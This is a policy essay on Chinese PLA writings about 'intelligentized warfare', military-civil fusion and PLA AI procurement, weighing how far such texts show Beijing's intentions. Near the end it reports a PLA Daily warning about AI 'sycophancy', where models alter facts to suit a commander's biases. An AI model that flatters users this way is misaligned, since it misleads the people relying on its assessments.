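# PLA writings on "intelligentized warfare" as evidence of how Beijing sees AI

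## What is intelligentized warfare, and who in China speaks for it?

Intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is Chinese military writers' term for the kind of war they expect once artificial intelligence matters as much in combat as information technology does now. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have published thousands of articles and commentaries about it, as have civilian academics and defence industry engineers. Most of this writing is in Chinese. Elsa Kania read it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has continued reading it.

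Both found authors who describe AI as a chance to catch up with or pass the United States. Commentators often go further and conclude that Beijing, meaning the Communist Party leadership, sees AI chiefly as a chance to gain power. This "opportunity reading" rests on texts that vary widely in authority.

### A Party army and its three stages

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Its chain of command ends at the Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. In July 2026, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command" (Reuters, *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports*, 2026). Officers who publish on AI answer to that chain of command, and openly criticizing the PLA can damage their careers.

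In 2020 Xi summed up the army's modernization as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, explains the three terms. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means using information technology to connect those weapons and collect data from them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage the resulting large amount of data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons.

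Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized forces would each find and track a hostile destroyer differently. A mechanized force sends out a patrol aircraft, whose crew spots the ship and radios its position to an officer, who marks it on a chart. The track goes out of date once the aircraft turns for home. In an informatized force, satellites, drones and coastal radars feed one digital picture that a missile battery can also see, but analysts still have to work out which of several hundred dots is the destroyer. An intelligentized force leaves that to software, which picks the ship out of the images, matches it to its radio emissions and predicts its course when cloud hides it. The software then sends a drone to look again and gives the commander a short list of options.

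Bresnick (2024) points out in the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the stages overlap. In one 2017 speech, Xi asked the PLA both to complete basic mechanization by 2020 and to speed up intelligentization.

PLA authors disagree about how new the third stage is. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida 2022) describes their positions. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University define intelligentized warfare as war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods" and expect a revolution like those that followed gunpowder and steam. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering thinks it will certainly be an upgrade and may become a revolution, depending on how far AI develops. The dispute matters for the opportunity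 reading because a break with the past would devalue some of the American lead in networks and sensors, whereas an upgrade would build on it.

### The official statements

AI entered the official vocabulary gradually. In its 2015 defence white paper, the government told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars". The white paper listed "intelligent" alongside stealthy and unmanned as a trait of new weapons, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* notes. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 plan) set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 and called for military-civil fusion, the joining of civilian and defence research, industry and procurement.

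Three months later, in his October 2017 report to the 19th Party Congress, Xi backed the military side himself, saying the Party would "speed up development of intelligent military", in the state-run China Daily's English version. The next defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2019), applied the word to war itself. It said war was moving towards its informatized form, "and intelligentized warfare is on the horizon", in Iida's translation.

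After that, the statements become instructions to build. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, directed the military to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". At the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (quoted in Yuan 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*).

The national legislature adopted the current plan, the 15th, in March 2026. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, repeats the formula about the three stages and the call for unmanned, intelligent forces, now paired with "counter-capabilities". It also calls for the PLA to make more use of its data "so as to develop an intelligent military system". According to Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, no earlier plan under Xi mentioned such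 a system or the development of data resources. The plan gives higher rank to a phrase already in official use. Yuan cites a defence ministry spokesperson who in November 2020 called building intelligent military systems a major trend worldwide. Tang also reads the large amount of repeated language as a sign that earlier reforms fell short.

On 30 July 2026 Xi used the phrase at a Politburo study session, where the leadership hears a lecture on a chosen subject. He told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the topics of these sessions as a sign of the leadership's priorities. But "gradually" sets no date, and Xi did not define the system.

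No one else with the authority to define intelligentized warfare seems to have done so either. Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that definitions of intelligentization remained purposefully vague. New Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect on 1 March 2026, and Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reports that they require study of the "winning mechanisms" of informatized and intelligentized war. This requirement suggests that the PLA still does not think it has settled how such wars are won. The PLA has not published the full text of the regulations. A classified doctrine may exist, but outside analysts cannot cite it.

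### Whose word counts for what

Without an official definition, foreign readers have to piece the concept together from lesser sources. The table ranks them from most to least authoritative.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches, Party documents and the state plans that follow from them | What the top leadership endorses in public | How the PLA would fight, or what leaders say in private |
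| Senior CMC officers | How the high command turns Party slogans into tasks | That the view will outlast the officer |
| Textbooks, such as the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* | What PLA academies teach | That the CMC has adopted it as doctrine |
| The journal *China Military Science* | What leading theorists argue about | Which side commanders favour |
| *PLA Daily* essays | Which ideas the army's editors want soldiers to read | A settled PLA position |
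| Individual scholars | The range of ideas in circulation | That anyone in command agrees |

Senior officers combine rank with knowledge, but they can lose their standing suddenly. In November 2025 Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chair of the CMC, called in the *People's Daily* for "substantive breakthroughs" in "new quality combat forces", Xi's term for military strength that draws on emerging technology. Hope notes in *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* that Zhang spent much of the same article warning against "two-faced individuals" in the ranks. The Party removed Zhang two months later. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), the official explanations cited corruption and the undermining of the CMC chairman's authority. Zhang's article still shows what the high command was saying in late 2025, but it is unclear whether his successors would endorse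 it.

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* is a National Defense University textbook, and it came out after the government had already described intelligentized war as on the horizon in a white paper. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) therefore goes too far in calling the book a "decisive doctrinal turn" and a roadmap for the PLA. Textbooks can feed into policy: Iida places the 2013 edition, which the Academy of Military Science published, among the discussions behind the 2015 white paper. But as far as the public record shows, the CMC has taught the idea to officers without ordering the army to fight by it.

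Foreigners probably overrate *PLA Daily* more than any other source. The Washington Times (2026) describes it as the mouthpiece of the CMC and reports that a US Air Force think tank saw "the imprimatur of orthodoxy" in one of its essays on air war. The paper may be orthodox in the sense that its editors would not print heresy, but they do print disagreement on important questions. In January 2019 Li Minghai of the National Defense University suggested in its pages that neural networks might one day make strategic decisions with no human involved. Three months later, in the same paper, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science proposed much tighter limits. They would give machines command authority in fast tactical work such as missile defence and hand over part of campaign planning, but at the strategic level they would keep AI as an aid and leave the final decision to people.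 It would be wrong to quote either essay as "the PLA's view" of autonomous command.

Repeated articles on a theme are better evidence of Beijing's views than any single essay. Wang and colleagues found that *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month between January 2024 and July 2025 on using AI to strengthen "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to hitting it. The articles came from organisations ranging from an air defence brigade to the National Defense University. That so many units wrote along the same lines for eighteen months suggests the theme was approved, even if the details remain open.

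Individual scholars rank last because they may lack information as well as authority. Bresnick warns that even authors with PLA posts may not know about the newest systems or may not be allowed to discuss them, and that censorship and self-censorship may skew what is published. He does not claim that the authors he cites have any influence. Wang and colleagues add that academic findings may not match what units do.

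Requests for proposal, in which the PLA publicly describes something it wants to buy and invites bids, fall outside the ranking. They record demand rather than opinion. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of them.

### Four steps from the articles to Beijing

"China believes the next revolution in military affairs will occur" when militaries move to intelligentized warfare, the Pentagon wrote in its latest annual report on the Chinese military, as California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes it. With "China" as the subject, a brigade officer writing in *PLA Daily* and the general secretary of the Party become one person. The opportunity reading depends on keeping them apart, because it needs four separate claims to be true:

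1. PLA authors treat AI as an opportunity for China.
2. Those authors represent the PLA's view.
3. The top leadership shares that view.
4. The leadership ranks the opportunity above its control at home.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Enthusiastic articles, however many there are, show that their writers are enthusiastic or think it wise to seem so, but they are not evidence of Xi's views.

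The official statements show that Xi wants an intelligentized army but are less clear about why. A leader who feared falling behind the United States would give the same orders as one who saw a chance to overtake it, and the military chapters of the 15th Five-Year Plan do not mention overtaking anyone. The closest passage is in the plan's opening chapter, on China's general circumstances. It lists faster technological breakthroughs among the "positive factors" that let China act more boldly abroad, and says that "strategic opportunities exist alongside risks and challenges". This gives some support to the claim that the leadership sees an opportunity, but the passage is about technology in general, not AI in war.

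PLA writings are least useful as evidence of how Beijing ranks opportunity against control. Wang and colleagues found little attention in them to political instability as a risk of adopting AI. This probably reflects the PLA's role more than confidence among China's top leaders, since officers whose job is foreign war have little reason to write about unrest at home. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* describes a force that concentrates on warfighting, with only a few exceptions, such as the Hong Kong garrison and the Tibet and Xinjiang commands, that also support internal security.

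Xi's address of 30 July 2026 allows a comparison because it deals with both the intelligent military system and political control, at least control of the army. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that he asked for the system and, a few paragraphs later, that he called it "imperative" to uphold the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and strengthen their political loyalty. He did not say which should take priority if the two conflict.

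## What did Kania and CSET find in PLA writings?

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, published in November 2017, four months after the 2017 plan, made the fullest early case that PLA authors see AI as an opening for China. Kania drew on Chinese government plans, military and civilian journals, patents and press reports, and called her work an initial review. Her summary is more strongly worded than her footnotes, and the footnotes matter for judging whether PLA authors see AI as an opportunity.

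### Kania's argument

Kania begins with the information-technology revolution, when the United States built up precision weapons, stealth and networked forces and the PLA struggled to keep pace. By 2017 PLA writers feared that AI would open another "generational gap". They measured the PLA against the American military, and the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, a 2014 initiative to restore the American edge with AI and robotics, added to their alarm.

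Fear alone would give the PLA a reason to copy the Americans, but Kania thought AI also offered a chance to surpass them, because the United States had no decisive lead in the field and might never get one. Private companies did much of the leading research, and China had strong ones. Chinese teams had dominated the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017. She expected China to benefit from state funding, a large pool of potential talent, huge stores of data and military-civil fusion. But she also noted that China lagged in AI chips and, by LinkedIn's count, had 50,000 people in AI jobs in early 2017, against 850,000 in the United States.

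From this she inferred that the PLA's strategy was changing. Since the 1990s it had concentrated on "trump card" weapons, which strike at weak points in American networks. These weapons disrupt the stronger side's way of fighting but don't give the PLA a better one. Kania argued that with AI the PLA could try to change what military strength consists of, and so overtake the United States without first matching its existing forces. She expected the PLA to keep using the older approach too, for instance with drone swarms that overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers.

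Kania writes that AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, did much to persuade PLA strategists of AI's military potential when it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in the spring of 2016. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and the CMC's Joint Staff Department cited the victory as a sign of AI's "tremendous potential" in command and planning. One commentary likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. This comparison overlooks that a commander works with missing and false information, while Go players see every stone and follow fixed rules. Kania named the fog of war and the shortage of data about an opponent as obstacles to automating command.

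The "singularity" in Kania's title is the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow. Some PLA writers expect commanders to move then from approving each action (being "in the loop") to supervising machines that act on their own (being "on the loop"). Ships' missile defences already work partly this way, because an officer who had to confirm every shot might react too late. These writers expect the same need for speed to spread across the battlefield. Kania doubted that the PLA would move to full autonomy soon, given its habit of centralizing control.

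Kania's caveats make it harder to treat these texts as the view of the PLA as a whole. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of AI in war, and she thought technical officers and commanders probably held different views. Concepts such as human-machine "fusion" seemed to her to lack clear definitions and to come mainly from American writings. She noticed a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm", although some writers warned that AI was not "all powerful". She learned from conversations with PLA academics that instructors knew the idea of intelligentization and that some had begun to teach it.

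By 2021 Kania was less tentative about the PLA's aim. She argued that the PLA wanted to overtake the American military, not just equal it, by seizing the initiative in a revolution in military affairs. She could now draw on Xi's October 2017 call for an intelligent military and on many more PLA essays and textbooks. She also tested the Chinese case against general theories of why armed forces innovate or imitate, and acknowledged that some PLA authors were sceptical.

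### CSET reads the engineers

In a 2020 CSET study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, Ryan Fedasiuk argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of what a military develops and that sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". To find the views of people closer to the technology, he read 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence industry engineers and academics at leading universities. He sorted their arguments by how they expected AI to affect military capabilities and strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first.

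These authors expected AI to improve detection, targeting and strikes, mainly through smarter munitions, drones and surveillance software. They also expected it to make war more dangerous, most often arguing that it could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. They worried that American advances, such as an AI-enabled anti-ship missile, could overwhelm Chinese air defences, and they frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up Chinese research. Fedasiuk found that they tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated projections. He compared their anxiety to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

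Bresnick told Lawfare that he began his 2024 study because he kept hearing in Washington that China cares less than the United States about AI risks, and nobody gave him satisfactory reasons for believing it. He spent about six months reading what Chinese experts had written. He searched China's main academic database for papers from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant papers, he read 130 in full and kept a detailed log of the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. The remaining 11 gave no affiliation or came from a ministry or from companies without clear defence links.

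The writers Bresnick studied tend to think that the PLA could overtake the American military if it fields AI quickly and well, though most also think the PLA is currently behind. A group at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, but Bresnick considers this an overstatement.

PLA writers describe specific problems that would compound in a project such as building a drone to identify warships. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy report that some military data is on paper and rarely digitized. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so much of the remaining data comes from exercises that lack the intensity of combat. Other writers say that sensors have difficulty telling military from civilian ships in crowded waters. Still others note that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may face,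 and that the PLA lacks standards for such tests. A commander would then have to decide whether to trust the drone without knowing why it makes its choices.

PLA writers are hopeful about what a well-trained, well-connected AI force could do one day, but doubtful about what the PLA has now. Some of their doubts, such as those about AI whose decisions can't be explained, apply to every military and so don't affect China's chance of catching up. Paper records, weak sensors and a lack of combat experience are particular disadvantages for China. The writers repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword", and most expect it to harm strategic stability, but they don't recommend restraint. They appear to favour building it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

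### Do other readers agree?

Newspapers give a somewhat different picture from journals. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), written for the American research organization CNA, examined 52 articles from official Chinese media, 69 per cent of them from *PLA Daily*. Several argued that AI could let the PLA catch up with or surpass American military technology. Most favoured keeping humans in command, especially at the strategic level, and a minority predicted that machines would eventually replace human commanders.

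Kania suggested in her report that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around the weaknesses of its personnel. However, none of the 52 articles proposed using AI to make up for the failings of PLA officers, though the CMC's own newspaper is unlikely to print such a proposal.

Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees with Kania more deeply. A retired US Navy intelligence officer, he sees intelligentized warfare as an extension of the PLA's existing plan for beating a strong opponent, which is to cripple its information networks and then destroy the scattered forces with long-range weapons. AI would help find the right targets in a network too complex for people to analyse in time. On that reading, the PLA is improving an old method more than changing the terms of competition. Every military scholar Dahm cites thinks China is well behind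 the United States.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (*International Affairs*, 2025) covers the longest period, with 140 Chinese papers from 1988 to 2022. Ninety of them mention the United States, and the article concludes that the Chinese writers concentrate on catching up with it rather than overtaking it. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University expressed the most anxiety about this in 2016. He argued that the PLA could gradually make up lost ground in mechanization and informatization, but might never recover if it fell behind in intelligentization, because war might not leave it enough time to catch up.

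| Reading | Texts | What the authors hope for | Where they place China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kania | Broad review up to 2017, with no fixed sample | Overtaking by changing how militaries fight | Close to catching up |
| Fedasiuk | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | Better detection, targeting and strikes | Behind, with the American lead overestimated |
| Dahm | Official military media, mainly 2019–2020 | A better way to paralyse enemy networks | Well behind |
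| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 media articles, 2017–2020 | In several articles, catching up or surpassing | No overall finding |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 2020–2022; 59 closely | A chance to leapfrog the United States | Behind, according to most |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 papers, 1988–2022 | Mostly catching up | Behind |

None of these researchers found a sizable group of PLA authors who believe China is ahead. Their findings therefore support a modest version of the claim that PLA authors treat AI as an opportunity. Many of these authors think a country that is behind has a better chance in AI than it had in earlier military technology. It is much less certain how many expect China to use that chance to take the lead.

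### A general on a bend in the road

Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, as saying that the PLA, faced with disruptive technology, must "seize the opportunity to change paradigms". Liu then warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

Kania's "change paradigms" translates *wandao chaoche*, a driving term for overtaking on a bend. A faster car can stay in front on a straight road, but on a bend the driver behind can take a tighter line and pass. By using this metaphor, Liu admits that China is behind and expresses hope that it now has a chance to overtake that it lacked before.

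Liu expressed both fear and a sense of opportunity, without saying which weighed more. His warning suggests fear, but fear alone could have led him to tell the PLA simply to match each American programme. In October 2017, four days after Xi's report to the Party Congress, the state broadcaster CCTV carried another statement in which Liu called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake on the curve. That statement leans further towards opportunity, though a general speaking in the week of a Party Congress had good reason to sound confident about the leader's programme.

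Liu also had an institutional interest in promoting this slogan. His commission guides defence research, and Kania compares its intended role to that of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The head of such a body gains attention and money if the army believes it must disrupt or be disrupted. Liu may be sincere, but this interest makes his slogan weak evidence of how the leadership ranks its motives.

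### From texts to intentions

Similar doubts apply to whole collections of articles, so counts drawn from them do not measure opinion across the officer corps. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's search for "intelligent warfare" favours people who already accept the term, and Bresnick's search for "deterrence" and "strategic stability" favours people who write about escalation. Bresnick then chose his 59 papers because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common such worries are among Chinese experts generally. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* acknowledges that this field attracts believers in AI's potential. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two of its rare dissenters, warned that bringing AI into the PLA could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

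The censorship that Bresnick warns of probably removes more expressions of doubt than of hope. He tries to correct for this by reading recommendations as disguised criticism. If an author urges China to develop better sensors, he infers that the author finds the present ones inadequate. This is reasonable but will sometimes mislead, because engineers recommend further work on almost everything. Published doubts still deserve more weight than published hopes, except for the claim that China trails the United States, which carries little risk because it supports the official call to modernize faster. Doubting whether anyone can trust AI in battle is riskier, because it questions a programme that Xi has endorsed.

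Some authors are plainly asking for money. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that domestic sensors are well below the standard of the best foreign ones, then called for an industrial policy to fund companies that make their components. Kania foresaw that the PLA's services might use intelligentization to compete with each other for resources. Bresnick argues that the authors write mainly for other Chinese experts, so they are unlikely to misrepresent technology on purpose. That is a good reason to doubt that the articles are meant to mislead foreign analysts, but it doesn't rule out lobbying, since a lobbyist would write for those same experts. The naval academy's complaint about paper records is harder to dismiss because its authors had no product to sell.

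Some of the ideas American readers find in PLA writings may also be American in origin. PLA authors have studied the Third Offset and Deep Green, a DARPA project of the mid-2000s that aimed to generate and compare courses of action for commanders. According to Dahm, they cite the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as evidence of American ambition. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same commission for its warning that China could take the lead in AI within a decade. Dahm finds that Chinese authors fit borrowed concepts into a strategy of their own, which partly answers the concern about borrowing. Even so, a country worried about being behind would be expected to study its rival's programmes closely, so this borrowing supports the opportunity reading less than an original Chinese theory of victory would.

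### Newer essays

All six readings stop by the end of 2022, when generative AI, which produces text, images and plans on request, was only beginning to attract wide attention. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts have since come to regard it as a core technology for decision support and for tracking changes on the battlefield.

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on two articles in *China Military Science*, and the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026) published a translation of the report. In one article, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants the PLA to gather vast amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce optimal plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology more cautiously propose that people and machines decide together, with algorithms helping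 commanders process information and draw up plans.

Zhu also argued that China can gain relatively large strategic advantages from fairly small investments. This is as clear a statement of opportunity as any in the older texts. But he was writing about hypersonic weapons and anti-ship ballistic missiles as well as unmanned systems. That is much closer to the 1990s "trump card" approach than to a new kind of war run by AI.

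In June 2026, *PLA Daily* called for action against AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to alter facts to suit a user's biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). A commander who already expects the enemy to retreat could ask such a model for an assessment and get his own opinion back with supporting detail. The newspaper has also maintained for years that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can keep to this position, and Zhu's proposal to automate decisions, reported the same month, gives some reason for doubt.

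## Has military-civil fusion delivered what the 2017 plan asked for?

Many of the Chinese engineers who could build the automated command systems described in the essays work for companies and universities outside the defence industry. Military-civil fusion is the leadership's way of getting their work to the PLA. Fusion takes money, licences and some of Xi's own time, so its record is a different kind of evidence from the essays.

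### What the plan asked for

The defence passage of the 2017 plan is only ten sentences long in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It falls under the fourth of six "focus tasks" and calls for AI to give "strong support to command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment" and other uses. "Military deduction" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for simulation, which means playing out a battle on a map or computer before fighting it. With AI, a staff could run the same landing thousands of times against a simulated enemy that changes its tactics.

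The passage also calls for mechanisms to "normalize communication and coordination" among research institutes, universities, companies and the military industry, which means setting up standing channels between them. For example, a university laboratory with a good algorithm for spotting ships in satellite images would know which naval office to call, could train the algorithm on naval data and would work to the same technical standards as the navy. The plan also calls for technology to move from defence projects into civilian products.

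The 2017 plan sets no measurable target for defence, so it is hard to say whether military-civil fusion has delivered what the plan asked for. The plan does set targets for the core AI industry, of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Its goal for defence is only that AI will be in wide use by 2025, the same goal it sets for fields such as medicine and farming. Outsiders can check whether the channels for military-civil fusion exist, who uses them and what the PLA has bought through them.

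### The machinery

Military-civil fusion predates Xi. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) recounts that Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods from 1978, and that Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007. English versions of the 2017 plan use "integration" because translators long used one English phrase for both policies. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* explains that "fusion" is closer to the newer Chinese term, and dates the launch of the national strategy to 2015.

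Since 2017 Xi has headed the Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion, a Party body that coordinates economic and defence policy. Provinces and some cities have set up their own versions. In August 2017, a month after the AI plan came out, a joint civilian and military science plan listed technologies to pursue together, including intelligent unmanned systems, quantum computing and brain-inspired intelligence. Local governments then wrote their own plans. Tianjin drafted the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* (CSET's translation of the title) partly to carry out the 2017 AI plan. The city also opened an AI fusion centre that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

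A small software company seeking a contract generally finds a notice on the procurement website that the CMC's Equipment Development Department opened in 2015, obtains whatever certificates the work requires, satisfies the secrecy rules and submits a bid. Getting the certificates has been the slow step. Kania (2023) reports in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to a congressional advisory commission, that about 1,000 private companies held the licence to research and produce weapons in 2016, and about 2,300 held a similar permit in 2018. The authorities have since cut the number of certificates from four to three.

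In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Kania and Lorand Laskai found that companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the necessary licences. The authorities chose tighter security over better technology, shutting out many of China's leading technology companies unless officials made an exception. The security firm Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

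The PLA has also tried faster ways to obtain technology. In 2017 the CMC's Science and Technology Commission set up a "rapid response" group in Shenzhen, much like the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to find commercial technology and get it delivered on short deadlines. The PLA's services also run contests, including one sponsored by the Rocket Force on recognizing objects in images, which could help missiles find their targets.

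### iFlytek and Hikvision

iFlytek, a speech recognition company, comes close to what the planners had in mind. It helped organize a contest in machine reading for military intelligence, which the Equipment Development Department directed. Its former subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, won 20 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other nontraditional vendor, CSET's term for a supplier that does not report being state-owned. One was for speech processing and translation, and another was for a system to support decisions, which is the first use the 2017 plan names.

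The label should be used with care, though. iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues found that iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group. iFlytek's voice recognition was also just as useful for state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, in which the company played a major part. It was therefore already familiar with the security services when iFlytek Digital began selling to the army in quantity.

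Hikvision, the surveillance camera maker, moved in the opposite direction, out of the defence sector. It grew out of a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned conglomerate that makes military radars and command systems and still controls the company. The Pentagon put Hikvision on its list of Chinese military companies in 2020. As a case of fusion, it looks more like Deng's policy than Xi's, because a defence institute entered a civilian market to earn money. CETC has easy access to Hikvision's image recognition through its ownership, but that does not prove that any particular product has reached the PLA.

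### Washington's picture and Kania's

Kania and Laskai wrote in a 2021 brief that no law required Chinese companies and researchers to share technology with the military. They were responding to claims such as that of Mike Pompeo, who said in 2020, as secretary of state, that they must do so "under penalty of law". The investor Peter Thiel had cited an amendment to China's constitution, but he seems to have confused it with the Party's constitution, which binds only Party members and lists fusion among several strategies for them to carry out. The national legislature took up the idea of a fusion law in 2012 but had not passed one when Kania testified in 2023.

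The absence of such a law does not protect a company whose technology the state badly wants, as Kania and Laskai acknowledged. They argued that officials can force a firm to hand over an invention but cannot run a weapons supply network by confiscation, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers. Companies also stall. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi printed it out on paper. In *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (Defense One, 2021), Kania and Laskai added that profits in global markets could far exceed anything the Chinese government offers for defence work.

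They therefore called fusion "primarily aspirational", and thought Washington had mistaken an ambition for a working system. Chinese experts estimated that 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. CNAS counted more than 35 fusion investment funds with a combined target of $68.5 billion, but there were signs that some did not spend what they raised or claimed more than they had. In her testimony two years later, Kania spoke of tens of billions of yuan between about 2016 and 2020, or several billion dollars. The wide gap between the two funding figures suggests that nobody outside China knows how much money reached laboratories.

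CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* objected that incomplete fusion is already dangerous, and pointed to a Reuters report that the genomics company BGI was working with the Chinese military. Kania and Laskai were measuring how much of the economy takes part, so this does not refute them. But a low percentage is less reassuring if the few companies involved are the ones that matter most to the military, and Kania accepted in 2023 that a small number of firms can have disproportionate influence.

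Her testimony was more worried overall. She thought the scale of fusion was probably on track to exceed comparable American efforts, called fusion a "critical enabler" of China's rise as a military power and warned of technological surprise. She still expected it to fall short of real fusion. She saw more progress in emerging industries than in traditional arms manufacturing, and thought waste and corruption were likely. She cited a report that the "rate" of fusion for China's first home-built aircraft carrier was nearly 80 per cent, though that figure could refer to suppliers, parts or cost.

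Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard her testimony, was less guarded than she had been. *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) credits fusion with "rapid progress in AI for defense applications" and points to patterns of investment and procurement. Public contracts allow a partial check of that claim.

### What the contracts show

CSET's first contract study, published in 2021, covered nearly 350 AI contracts from 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010 rather than the old state arms makers. For the second study, McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and language models to collect 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. Award notices record who won each contract, unlike the requests for proposal in CSET's 2026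 study.

The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is small next to China's yearly military spending of several hundred billion dollars. Classified contracts, which probably cover the most important systems, do not appear. The notices therefore show how widely the PLA shops for AI but very little about how much it spends.

State companies and research institutes with long-standing defence ties made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state company. Among the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, however, McFaul and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent were nontraditional vendors. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than any other group.

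| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

State companies won about 63 per cent of these suppliers' contracts by value, and nontraditional vendors won about 26 per cent. The nontraditional vendors are getting many small contracts. The category also depends on how companies describe themselves, and the study accepts that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

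In CSET's bidding data, which it warns are incomplete, nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, the same share as research institutions and close to the 63 per cent won by state companies. These similar rates seem to be a good sign for competition, but each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so the data omit companies that came fourth or lower. If small firms finish outside the top three more often than CETC does, their real success rate is worse than these figures.

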